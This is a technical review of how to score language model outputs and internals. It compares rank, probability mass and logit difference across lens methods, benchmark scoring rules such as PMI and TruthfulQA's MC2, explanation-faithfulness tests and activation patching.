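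To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. In experiments by Gurnee and colleagues, the Jacobian lens ranked "spider" near the top at intermediate layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, "8".

To test this more widely, they collected six sets of prompts. Each prompt has a known intermediate concept that is absent from the input and differs from the predicted output. A lens recovers a concept "at k" if the concept is among its top k tokens at any layer. They measured the share of concepts recovered at a range of k and combined the results into one score, which equals 1 if the lens always ranks the concept first. The Jacobian lens scored higher than the logit lens and the tuned lens on all six sets. Its advantage over the logit lens was modest on two-step factual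 questions and word associations, and substantial on the sets that involved translation, arithmetic, rhymes and misspelled words. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on two of the sets, where the next token was a full stop or a line break.

Rank suits this task better than a probability threshold because a state can hold many concepts at once. Gurnee and colleagues estimate that a typical state in the middle layers combines about 25 token directions at above-chance strength. The softmax makes most of these directions look negligible. If one concept leads nine others by 3 logits and all other tokens are far behind, it gets 69 per cent of the probability and the others get about 3.4 per cent each. A threshold of 5 per cent would find only the leading concept, while the top ten tokens would include all ten.

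Ranks can also show the order in which a model computes things. Claude Opus 4.5, given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", has to compute 21, then 42, then 49. All three numbers ranked low in the lens for the first third of the network, then rose together until they separated about 71 per cent of the way through. The number 21 reached rank 1 first, 42 followed about 8 percentage points of depth later, and 49 reached the top only in the last layers. In activation patching, the numbers affected the calculation at the same depths.

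Counting a success at any layer gives a token many chances to rank high by accident. If a token's rank in a vocabulary of 50,257 were random, it would be in the top 10 of a single reading about 0.02 per cent of the time. Over 25 layers and 20 positions, the chance of it reaching the top 10 at least once could approach 10 per cent. A study that searches many readings therefore needs a control. In one experiment, the researchers told models to think about something, such as citrus fruits, while copying an unrelated sentence, and counted a success if the target ranked first at any layer and position. Without any instruction, the success rate was close to zero, so accidental first places can't explain the successes with the instruction.

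In another control, the target appeared in the prompt with no instruction to think about it, and it still ranked first on most trials. Telling the model to concentrate on it made this only modestly more common. Ranking first in the lens is therefore good evidence that the concept is active, but much weaker evidence that the model is following an instruction to think about it.

A high rank also doesn't show that later layers use a concept, so the researchers swapped a state's components along two token directions, such as "spider" and "ant", and left the rest unchanged. After this swap, the model's top answer to the question about legs changed from "8" to "6". They repeated the test on 50 two-step questions with randomly chosen replacements from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the top output in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both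 Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The direction for "spider" might contain some of the direction for "8", in which case the swap would change the answer without changing any reasoning. To check, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers themselves. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it computes the answer.

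Their clearest example of a high rank without a causal role comes from eight passages in various languages. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared among the top three lens tokens about as often when the model was continuing the text as when it was naming the language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language the model named, and when the model was asked for a famous author in that language, the swap changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when someone had inserted a French sentence.

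### Frequent tokens and the test on GPT-2

A lens may rank a token highly because the token is common. The derivation by Gong and colleagues covers models whose final normalisation only rescales. Some models, including GPT-2, also add a constant vector at that step, and after multiplication by the unembedding matrix this gives each token its own fixed bonus, b_w:

logit of w = (d_w · h) / r(J h) + b_w

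The shared divisor can now change the order. Suppose A and B have inner products of 6 and 4, and bonuses of 0 and 1. With a divisor of 1, their logits are 6 and 5, so A ranks first. With a divisor of 4, their logits are 1.5 and 2, so B ranks first. The larger the divisor, the more the ranking depends on the bonuses, which don't change with the prompt.

An informal replication attempt on GPT-2, which was not peer-reviewed, found that these bonuses do favour common words. A token's bonus had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of its frequency. Removing the bonuses made both lenses look far worse at predicting the next token. At the earliest layer, the median rank of the model's own top token worsened from 43 to 910 under the logit lens, and from 2,759 to 40,992 under the Jacobian lens. Much of the apparent accuracy at that layer therefore came from a preference for common tokens.

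The same attempt produced the main negative result for the Jacobian lens so far. The logit lens gave the model's top next token a better rank than the Jacobian lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The experimenter fitted the Jacobian lens on only 30 text sequences, but using 150 did not help. The small number of sequences may not fully explain the result, because Gurnee and colleagues found that 10 prompts were enough for their lens to beat the others on Sonnet 4.5, although GPT-2 might need more.

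The main comparison, however, used next-token prediction, the task on which Gurnee and colleagues report that their own lens does worst. It didn't test whether the lens recovers a known unspoken concept. The Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting tokens one to five places ahead. That result is harder to dismiss, because the averaging is supposed to capture effects on later text. Both GPT-2 models are very small by current standards, and Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether small models have the structure their lens is meant to detect.

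Results on larger open models are more favourable. Outside researchers reproduced several of the original experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B with a lens averaged over 25 prompts. They considered the lens more useful for suggesting hypotheses about a model's reasoning than for confirming them. Gong and colleagues built on the lens in five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters and found that it could often reveal the first token of an unspoken phrase.

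Even without a fixed bonus, a token can score higher because its unembedding column is longer. Suppose the normalised vector has length 1, A's column has length 2 and a cosine similarity of 0.3 with that vector, and B's column has length 1 and a similarity of 0.5. A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.5, so A ranks first although B's direction is the better match. The standard Jacobian lens keeps these lengths. Gong and colleagues use it to pick starting tokens but remove the lengths when they score finished concepts against vocabulary tokens, so the same state can produce two different rankings.

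A simple check is to subtract a token's score on control prompts from its original score. This cancels any fixed bonus, though a longer column still magnifies any real change. Reading the tokens at the top of the list also helps. In the GPT-2 test, a lens that kept only the largest 1 per cent of the entries in the Jacobian matrix appeared to beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But only nine different tokens ever ranked first across 60 prompts, and all were generic filler such as commas and spaces.

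### Full vocabulary or a short list

A token at rank 50 out of 50,257 is in the top 0.1 per cent, but its probability can't exceed 2 per cent and may be far lower. If the top token has probability 0.99, the 49 tokens from rank 2 to rank 50 share at most 0.01, so the one at rank 50 has at most about 0.0002. A probability that low hardly matters for a claim about output, but rank 50 may still be informative about an intermediate state if the same token usually ranks in the thousands.

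Full-vocabulary rank also depends on tokens unrelated to the question. If an intervention raises 40 unrelated tokens above A, A's rank can fall from 5 to 45 while its logit and its lead over B stay the same. Similarly, forms of one word, such as "spider", " spider", " Spider" and " spiders", can take four of the top ten places and push out other concepts. Gurnee and colleagues address this by looking for a small set of token directions that together reconstruct the state, which usually gives a less repetitive list than taking the top tokens.

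Vocabulary size complicates comparisons between models in the same way. Rank 50 is in the top 0.1 per cent of GPT-2's vocabulary but in the top 0.02 per cent of a vocabulary with 250,000 entries. The larger vocabulary may also contain more forms of each word.

Candidate rank removes all this interference, because tokens outside the list can't affect it. But it also doesn't show whether the candidates are plausible. In the earlier example from Guo and colleagues, "5" ranked first among the permitted answers with a probability of about 5 in a trillion. A study of which answer a model favours can reasonably use candidate rank, as long as it also reports the best candidate's full-vocabulary rank or the candidates' combined probability.

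The full vocabulary is also a limited list, since it contains only single tokens. When a model has to infer "black hole", a token-level lens can at best rank "black" highly, and "black" could equally begin "black coffee". Gong and colleagues treat high-ranking tokens as the beginnings of possible phrases, let the model complete them, and derive a vector for each phrase. They then rank the phrases alongside the ordinary tokens.

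They tested this on 2,400 prompts that each describe an unnamed concept of several tokens through indirect clues. Averaged over five models, the correct phrase reached the top ten at some layer on 36.6 per cent of the prompts with the Jacobian lens as the starting point, and on 54.5 per cent with a related method called the R-lens. When they added the correct phrase to the list by hand, it reached the top ten on 80 to 99 per cent of the prompts, depending on the model and the lens. Most failures therefore happened because the correct phrase was missing from the list, rather than because it ranked low.

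### Ranking answer options at every layer

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, use candidate rank to study where in the network a model settles on an answer. They tested four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on 100 four-option multiple-choice questions from each of four datasets. At every layer, they applied the logit lens at the position just before the answer and ranked the four option letters by logit. They then took each question's top-ranked letter in the final layer and averaged its rank at each earlier layer across questions. The "hard decision layer" is the layer where this average rank improves most.

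In Qwen3-4B, this was layer 25 of 36 on all four datasets. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the final answer had an average rank of 2.42 at layer 24, close to the 2.5 expected by chance, and 1.01 at layer 25. An average of 1.01 over 100 questions means the final answer already ranked first on 99 of them. Accuracy, the share of questions where the correct letter ranked first, averaged 26 per cent over the earlier layers and 87 per cent from layer 25 onwards.

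Candidate rank works well here because it puts four models on one scale, although they have different vocabularies and logits of different sizes. It also shows that the change happened at the same layer for nearly every question. A rank always changes abruptly when one logit overtakes another, even if both logits move smoothly, so a sudden change on a single question would mean little. For the average over 100 questions to change suddenly, most of the overtaking has to happen at the same layer, and sorting the logits can't cause that.

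The word "decision" fits the other models less well. In Llama-3.1-8B, the change came at layer 18 of 32 on three of the datasets. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test of academic knowledge, the final answer's average rank improved only from 2.72 to 1.97 at that layer, so a different letter still ranked first on at least 33 of the 100 questions. Llama's accuracy also kept improving after that layer. On the science questions in QASC, it averaged 59 per cent from layer 18 onwards and reached 74 per cent at the final layer.

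The layer's position was the same before and after further training in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was Llama on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, where it moved from layer 23 to layer 18.

The choice of labels also affected how clear the pattern was. With letters, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on QASC averaged 70 per cent from layer 25 onwards and ended at 72 per cent. With Roman numerals, it averaged 57 per cent over the same layers and ended at 77 per cent, and much more of the improvement came late. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal note that an intermediate layer might represent an option in another form, such as "b" or "second", which their ranking doesn't count.

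The ranking at layer 25 doesn't show how far the top letter is ahead of the second. If the lead is tiny, a small change to the prompt might reverse it, and calling the model committed would be misleading. The researchers had already recorded the four logits at every layer, so they could have reported the lead alongside the rank.

The ranking also doesn't show whether any of the four letters was a likely output at that point. This matters for the paper's suggestion to save computation by removing the layers after the decision, up to 44 per cent of them in Llama. If software picks the highest of the four letters, the shortened model only needs to rank those letters correctly. If the model generates its answer by greedy decoding, the right letter must outrank every other token in the vocabulary, which sorting four logits doesn't test.

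## The case for probability mass

For anyone who cares about what a model writes over many runs, probability mass is the relevant measure of preference. If software samples at temperature 1 from a model that gives "Yes" 0.55 and "No" 0.45, about 45% of users will get "No", although "Yes" always ranks first. Probabilities, unlike ranks, can also be added across an answer's spellings and synonyms, and they change even when an influence on the model is too weak to alter its top answer.

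### How often the output is grammatical

*Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Newman, Ang and colleagues, 2021) separated two questions that earlier tests of grammar had treated as one. Those tests compared two forms of a few hand-picked verbs, as in "The keys to the cabinet is/are on the table", and scored each pair as right if the model gave the correct form more probability and wrong otherwise.

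Suppose the only possible verbs are "are" at 0.60, "is" at 0.10, "exist" at 0.10 and "exists" at 0.20. A test that uses only the verb "to be" gives this model a perfect 1.0. Newman and colleagues propose two replacements. Equal weighting makes the same comparison for every verb in a long list and averages the results. Here it gives 0.5, because the model gets "exist" wrong. Model weighting uses the probabilities themselves:

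score = (sum over correct forms) / (sum over correct and incorrect forms)

This gives 0.7, the chance that a sampled verb is correct, provided that it is one of the listed forms.

The researchers tried both scores on GPT-2 XL and on three models that fill in a blank in a sentence, including BERT. Each model's list had between 980 and 1,265 verbs. The table shows some of the results. A sentential complement is a clause that completes a verb such as "said".

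| Model and position of the verb | Hand-picked verbs | Equal weighting | Model weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, sentential complement | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| BERT cased, sentential complement | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| GPT-2 XL, simple sentence | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| BERT cased, inside an object relative clause | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

In the first row, GPT-2 XL gives the wrong form more probability for about a third of verbs, yet when it produces a listed verb, the form is right 96 per cent of the time. Both hold because its mistakes are mostly on verbs it would rarely write. Equal weighting better tests whether the model has learned a general rule, while model weighting better predicts the text it will produce. Newman and colleagues caution against comparing the columns directly, because one averages pass-or-fail results and the other averages probabilities.

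One of their examples is "The senators that the skater [blank] are young", where the verb should be singular. The hand-picked verbs were "like", "hate" and "love", and BERT got "like" wrong, for a score of 0.67. But its most probable verbs were all correctly singular: "meets" at 0.20, and "encounters" and "sees" at 0.057 each. Their plural forms had 0.048, 0.023 and 0.019, so BERT gets all three right in a pairwise comparison. By mass, the correct forms have 0.314 of 0.404, or 78 per cent, so sampling from these six forms would produce a wrong one more than a fifth of the time. Probability mass corrects the low score from the hand-picked verbs and also shows this error rate, which the pairwise score does not.

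The forecast holds only for the distribution that the software samples from, and many systems discard the least probable tokens before sampling. On one type of sentence, BERT produced a correct form 91 per cent of the time when sampling from the full distribution, and 97 per cent when sampling from only the top 60 per cent of the mass. Some apparent errors may also be legitimate text. GPT-2's predictions use only the words before the verb, and "The officer" can continue as "experience is overwhelming", where "experience" is a noun rather than a verb.

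### Mass lost to synonyms

A model that scores answers as text spreads probability over every possible string, including correct answers that are not among the options. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) uses the question "A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?", with the options "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A model may put much of its probability on "Bathtub", a good answer that is not an option. Because all probabilities add up to 1, this leaves less for "Whirlpool bath", and "Puddle" can score higher. In another example, GPT-3 correctly chooses "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but it chooses "Canada" if the other option reads "U.S. of A.".

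Adding up the synonyms would solve the problem, as it did for the forms of "yes" and "no", but nobody can list every way to say "bathtub". Holtzman and colleagues instead divide out how common each string is in that kind of text:

score of y = P(y | question) / P(y | short generic prompt)

For this dataset, the generic prompt is "? the answer is:". The logarithm of the score is called domain conditional pointwise mutual information (PMI). Suppose "Puddle" has probability 0.002 after the question and 0.0001 after the generic prompt, while "Whirlpool bath" has 0.0008 and 0.000004. "Puddle" is more probable after the question, but that is only 20 times its probability after the generic prompt, compared with 200 times for "Whirlpool bath". The correction therefore picks "Whirlpool bath".

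The table gives the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion parameters, under three scoring rules. The middle rule averages the log probability over the answer's tokens.

| Dataset | Raw probability | Average per token | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| COPA | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
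| HellaSwag | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

PMI did best on most of the datasets they tried, but it did clearly worse on the last two here. To test their explanation, the researchers reversed the task in COPA, where a model picks the more plausible cause or effect. They scored the premise after each option, instead of scoring an option such as "it was 3 AM" after "The bar closed because". The scored string is then the same for every option, so no option can lose mass to its synonyms. All the scoring rules did well in this version, which supports their explanation for COPA.

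The correction also changes what the score measures. A ratio of 200 means that the question made an answer much more likely, but the model may still almost never write it. The experiments are good evidence that the probability of a single string understates support for the idea behind it, but the corrected score doesn't measure how often the idea will appear.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) made the hypothesis easier to test. It measures the competition as the mass on all synonyms of the options minus the mass on the options themselves, which would be 0.21 for " Yes" and " No" in the earlier example. It also shows that competition can't change the answer if the mass outside the options is smaller than the gap between the top two. If the options have 0.60 and 0.25, the second would reach only 0.40 even if the remaining 0.15 all belonged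 to its synonyms. If they have 0.30 and 0.20, synonyms in the remaining 0.50 could reverse the result. According to the paper, prompts that move more mass onto the options don't always make the model more accurate, so missing mass can't explain every wrong answer.

Researchers still use the correction, but selectively. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) applies PMI to ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, and divides by the number of characters for ARC-Easy and HellaSwag. These choices fit the 2021 results. The choice for ARC-Easy also fits a newer test in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), where an English-only model with about a billion parameters scored 71.6 per cent with raw probability and 61.2 with PMI. A Spanish-only counterpart trailed it by 5.3 points on raw probability and by 4.4 on PMI. When the models wrote out their answers instead, the gap disappeared,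 although both got only about 33 per cent. None of the corrections tested removed the effect of phrasing on the probabilities.

The choice of correction can matter as much as the model. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) reports that three scoring rules picked the same option only about 58 to 63 per cent of the time. The researchers also had to abandon a generic prompt that didn't list the options, because an option's baseline probability depends on whether the prompt shows a list and how long the list is. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for such tests, similarly objects to adjusting scores by character count, since it is hard to justify changing the score of "yes" relative to "no" based on their number of letters.

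### Two scores for truthfulness

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a popular misconception. The best model tested was truthful on 58 per cent of them, compared with 94 per cent for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. Those models are now old, but researchers still use the benchmark's two multiple-choice scores, one based on rank and the other on mass.

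MC1 checks whether the single best true answer has a higher probability than all the false ones. MC2 uses a list with several true and several false answers, and *TruthFlow* (2025) gives its formula:

MC2 = (sum over true answers) / (sum over true and false answers)

Take a question with two true and two false answers, and rescale the probabilities of the four to add up to 1.

| | Model X | Model Y |
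|---|---|---|
| Best true answer | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Other true answer | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| First false answer | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Second false answer | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| MC1 | 1 | 0 |
| MC2 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Model X passes MC1, but if it sampled from these four answers, it would give a false one 55 per cent of the time. Model Y would give a true answer 55 per cent of the time, but it fails MC1 because its probability is split between two true answers, which leaves a false answer ranked first.

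Papers define MC2 differently. *No One Size Fits All* (2026) defines it as the true answers' share of the probability, but *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) defines it as the proportion of questions on which the true answers have more mass than the false ones. The second definition reduces the mass on each question to a pass or a fail. If the true answers' share were 0.51 on every question, a model would score 51 per cent under the first definition and 100 per cent under the second.

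The share also depends on which answers the benchmark's writers listed. If they added another true wording with half as much probability as Model X's best answer, X's score would rise from 0.45 to 0.65 / 1.20, or 0.54. A model that gave every listed answer equal probability would score the fraction of listed answers that are true. MC1 has a similar problem with list length. Its questions have between 2 and 13 answers, and *Scaling Language Models* (2021) gives a random baseline of 22.6 per cent.

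Answer length can also make MC2 behave much like MC1. The answers are often whole sentences, and longer ones usually have a much lower probability. If two answers differ by 5 in log probability, the more probable one is about 148 times as likely and has more than 99 per cent of their shared mass. MC2 is then close to 0 or 1 on that question and reflects answer length as well as the model's belief.

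### Shifts that leave the answer unchanged

During training, the probability of a correct answer can rise for a long time before it exceeds the probability of every alternative, and accuracy stays flat until then. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters when developers compare small models early in training. They evaluated 26 models with 2 billion parameters at 11 checkpoints each, on 80 tasks in four languages. They judged a scoring method good if its scores improved steadily as training continued, were clearly above chance and ranked the models consistently from one checkpoint to the next.

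Averaged over these criteria, the probability of the correct answer won 93 per cent of its comparisons with other metrics, and accuracy won 6 per cent. In three larger models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, probability won 63 per cent and accuracy 37 per cent. On steady improvement alone, accuracy won 53 per cent of its comparisons in the larger models, and probability won 44 per cent. Probability therefore has its clearest advantage when models are weak and rank few correct answers first. Qian and colleagues call the effect of size suggestive, since they tested only three larger models.

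There is also reason for caution about the 93 per cent figure, because the answer probability it is based on ignores the wrong options. A model that only becomes more fluent can give every option more probability, which would steadily improve its score without making it any better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The same argument for measuring shifts applies to tests of whether a model's explanation names what influenced its answer. The Counterfactual Test, from 2023, inserts a word into a question and fails the explanation if the model's top answer changes but the explanation doesn't mention the word. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, object that this test counts a word as influential if it moves an answer from 49 to 51 per cent, but as irrelevant if it moves the answer from 1 to 49 per cent. With two possible answers, the second shift is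 24 times as large as the first.

Their replacement has three steps.

1. Insert a word and measure the total variation distance between the answer distributions before and after, TVD = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|. It is 0 if nothing changed and 1 if all the probability moved to answers that had none. The two words above score 0.02 and 0.48.
2. Record whether the explanation mentions the word, as 1 or 0.
3. Over many insertions, compute the correlation between the distance and the mentions. They call this the Correlational Counterfactual Test, or CCT.

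In one example, the model judges whether "The horses are scrawny" follows from a sentence about a carriage pulled by four horses. Describing the horses as "joyous" changed the top answer from "neutral" to "contradiction", with a distance of 0.70. In another, adding "gloriously" to a sentence about children playing produced a distance of 0.21, and the explanation repeated the word. But the top answer stayed "contradiction", so the older test would not count this case.

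The new measure reversed a conclusion about three datasets. The table shows the results for Llama-2 70B when it answered first and explained afterwards.

| Dataset | Answer-changing words the explanation left out | CCT |
|---|---|---|
| ECQA (common-sense questions) | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ComVE (spotting the nonsensical sentence) | 70.0% | 0.172 |

ECQA's explanations score best on the older test and worst on the new one. They are long and repeat much of the question, so they mention inserted words whether or not those words had any effect. An explanation that copied the whole question would pass the older test perfectly without showing which words mattered.

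But the CCT differs from the original test in two ways. It measures shifts in probability rather than changed answers, and it also penalises explanations for mentioning words that had no influence. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) separated the two with phi-CCT, which keeps the correlation but records only whether the top answer changed. Across 75 models and many prompts, phi-CCT explained 92 per cent of the variance in the CCT, while the original test explained 9 per cent. Most of the improvement in 2024 therefore came from the correlation, and very little came from the probabilities.

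This is the strongest evidence against the claim in the 2024 title, and it comes from the same lead author. The follow-up paper reports that shifts like the one from 1 to 49 per cent are rare, because most inserted words barely change the probabilities. It recommends phi-CCT as a replacement but keeps probabilities for examining individual examples. However, the result covers averages over thousands of random insertions. A researcher who asks whether one particular word influenced one decision still loses information by recording only the top prediction.

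Researchers still use both kinds of measure. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) converts several pass-or-fail tests of explanations into tests of how far the prediction scores move. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to eight models that answer questions about images, by deleting an object such as a backpack from the picture. It compares explanations written after the answer with reasoning written before it. On one dataset, the binary score was 0.951 for the explanations and 0.930 for the reasoning, while the correlation with the probability shift was 0.303 and 0.200 respectively. The correlation was higher for the explanations in all 16 comparisons.

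The binary score was high because an example could fail only if the top answer changed, which rarely happened. But that score isn't phi-CCT, so this comparison also mixes the effect of the correlation with the effect of the probabilities.

The same experiment shows why a shift should be compared with a baseline. Qwen3.5-9B's answers moved by 0.096 on average when the image editor removed an object, but they also moved by 0.035 when it processed pictures without removing anything. More than a third of the average shift could therefore come from the editing itself. Counting changed answers has the same problem, since 9.4 per cent of the top answers changed with a removal and 3.6 per cent changed without one.

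### Competing tokens and the ends of the scale

A token's probability can fall just because another token's rises. The fall is correct as a measure of what the model will write, since the model will write that token less often. To compare only the candidate tokens, one can rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, as the image study does before it measures a shift. This removes the influence of all other tokens.

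But rescaling can hide a large change. Suppose two answers have probability 0.45 each before an intervention and 0.05 each afterwards. Rescaled to sum to 1, they have 0.50 each both times, so the measured shift is zero, although the model has almost stopped giving either answer. With a third category for everything else, the distribution goes from 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 to 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90, a shift of 0.80.

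A second objection is that probability is compressed near 0 and 1, where a large change in logits changes the probability only slightly. Siegel and colleagues chose total variation distance partly for this reason, since a shift between two tiny probabilities is unlikely to affect the answer. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 is tenfold, but the token is sampled less than one extra time per thousand, so a forecast of typical behaviour should give the change little weight.

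Differences in probability mass give too little weight to rare outputs when those outputs matter. If a model's chance of a safe reply rises from 0.98 to 0.998, the gain is under 2 percentage points, but unsafe replies fall from 20 in a thousand to 2. Probability mass does show this drop if the researcher reports the mass on unsafe replies and compares the two values as a ratio. The problem is more serious when researchers use probability to find which parts of a network cause an output, because it can miss components that push against an already unlikely answer.

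### Calibration and post-training

Probabilities are calibrated if they match some frequency outside the model. A model's confidence is calibrated, for example, if answers given a probability of 0.8 are correct about 80 per cent of the time. A claim that the model is 80 per cent sure, or that 80 per cent of people would agree, requires calibration. A claim about how often the model will output a token doesn't, because tokens are sampled from the model's probabilities whether or not the model is right about the world.

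*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports that models' probabilities are often a poor match for the distribution a task calls for, as when a prompt asks for a random draw. This happens even when the prompt specifies the distribution. The researchers trained 12 models on draws from mathematical distributions, and the match improved substantially, including on types of distribution that were not in the training data. For open-ended random requests, the trained models used ten to a hundred times as many different first tokens as before. The earlier narrow distributions were therefore partly a product of training and should not be read as fixed preferences.

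Post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, is the most important case. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compared models before and after instruction tuning, a common form of post-training. Tuning lowered the entropy of the models' distributions, making them sharper, but made the models worse at predicting text, as measured by log loss (the average negative log probability given to the actual next token). Lowering the temperature had the same two effects. But larger models changed more under instruction tuning, so one temperature setting can't reproduce its effect in models of every size.

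Sharpening alone can widen a probability gap, just as lowering the temperature does. If post-training multiplied all the logits by 5, two answers with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 would move to 0.88 and 0.12. Real post-training also changes which answers a model favours, and the probability gap alone isn't enough to separate the two effects.

*Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) reports three measures for multiple-choice questions, which separate how sharp a model's distribution is from how much it favors the correct answer: the entropy over the options, the gap between the top two, and the mean probability of the correct one. Lower entropy and a larger gap show that the distribution is sharper, but only a rise in the mean probability of the correct option shows that the sharpening favors the right answer. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B,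 which started with high entropy, gave the correct option more probability on average both after fine-tuning and when they reasoned step by step. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B started with low entropy, and step-by-step reasoning sharpened their distributions somewhat but barely changed the probability of the correct answer.

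## The case for the logit difference

Predicting what a model will write requires probabilities, but many researchers who study how a network arrives at an answer prefer the logit difference. Each attention head and feedforward network changes the logit difference between two tokens by an amount that depends only slightly on the rest of the residual stream. A token's probability also depends on every other token's logit, and its rank changes only when its logit rises above or falls below another token's. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several measures in any patching experiment, and when the measures disagree, they trust the logit difference most.

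### Adding up contributions

Write c_1, c_2 and so on for the vectors that the components add to the residual stream, and u_A and u_B for the unembedding columns of tokens A and B. Leaving out the final normalisation,

z_A − z_B = c_1 · (u_A − u_B) + c_2 · (u_A − u_B) + …

Each term is one component's direct contribution, and together they make up the whole difference. Probabilities don't split this way.

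Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the sentence "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Imagine a component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1. It adds 1 to the logit difference between Mary and John whatever the other components do, but its effect on Mary's probability depends on that probability's starting value. They argue that a component can easily add a fixed amount to a logit difference but can't easily multiply the difference by 1.5 or add 20 percentage points to a probability. They allow for exceptions, such as a component whose output depends on the current logit difference.

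The contributions add up in the final state, but the effects of patching often don't, because changing one component also changes what later ones do. Some networks have backup heads, which take over part of another head's work when a researcher disables that head. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup restored about 70% of what was lost. At that rate, disabling a head that contributes 1 logit would lower the logit difference by only about 0.3.

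Zhang and Nanda tested something close to additivity by restoring several adjacent feedforward layers at once and comparing the result with the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. Measured by probability, the highest joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the highest sum for windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers. Some excess is unsurprising with probability, because equal changes in logits can change it by different amounts. But the joint effect was typically at least 20 per cent larger across both measures and both ways of corrupting the prompt. Zhang and Nanda suggest that restoring neighbouring layers together stops corrupted information from passing between them, or that the layers carry out one step together.

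### The final normalisation

The final normalisation divides the state by its scale, r, so the logit difference is the sum above divided by r, with small adjustments for learned weights. Because r depends on the whole state, no component's contribution is strictly independent of the others.

Suppose the terms add up to 6 and r is 2, so the logit difference is 3. One component supplies 1 of the 6. If a researcher removes it and holds r at 2, the difference falls by 0.50, to 2.50. If the removal also shrinks r to 1.9, the difference falls by only 0.37, to 2.63.

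Researchers usually hold the normalisation scale r fixed. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, justify treating normalisation as nearly linear because r varies little between inputs in a trained model. The approximation fails for components that act mainly through r. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, cites earlier work on entropy neurons, which write into directions that the unembedding amplifies very little. Such a neuron adds almost nothing directly to any logit, but it increases r, which shrinks every logit difference as a higher temperature does. Holding r fixed would make the neuron's contribution look negligible.

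### Effects that cancel

Raising both candidates' logits by the same amount leaves their difference unchanged. Zhang and Nanda consider a head that boosts every name. Suppose "Mary" has probability 0.10, "John" has 0.05, and the remaining 0.85 is on words that aren't names. If the head adds 2 to the logits of both names, "Mary" rises to 0.38 and "John" to 0.19. The head has a large effect on the probability of "Mary" but none on the logit difference, because it favors neither name over the other.

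Both results are correct. The head helps the model produce a name, so researchers studying how the model predicts that a name comes next would want to find it. Those studying how the model picks the right name would want to exclude it. The logit difference does this automatically, but the logarithm of Mary's probability doesn't, since it also rises, by 1.33.

### The Eiffel Tower prompt

The patching experiment on GPT-2 medium, where rank jumped around layer 15 and probability around layer 17, used the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The log probability of the right answer levelled off after layer 17 and its probability after layer 18. Neither can rise much further when the probability is close to 1, even if the answer's lead in logits keeps growing. A rise in probability from 0.98 to 0.998 adds only 0.018 to the log probability, but it adds 2.3 to the answer's logit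 relative to the rest of the vocabulary.

Rank has a different fault, which is that it changes only when one token overtakes another. Suppose five components each add 1 logit to the right answer, which trails the top token by 4.5 in the corrupted run. Restoring any one of them alone leaves the rank unchanged, so all five look irrelevant. If four are already restored, restoring the fifth changes the top token, and that component appears solely responsible. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend continuous measures for finding the parts of a circuit, the set of components responsible for a behaviour. They accept accuracy for checking whether a finished circuit still gives the right answer.

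The table gives their assessment of four measures.

| | Continuous | Linear in the logits | Unaffected by a boost to both names | Can improve when a patch damages the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Log probability | Yes | Not near probability 1 | No | No |
| Probability | Yes | No | No | No |
| Rank or accuracy | No | No | No | No |

The last column describes a fault, and of these four measures only the logit difference has it.

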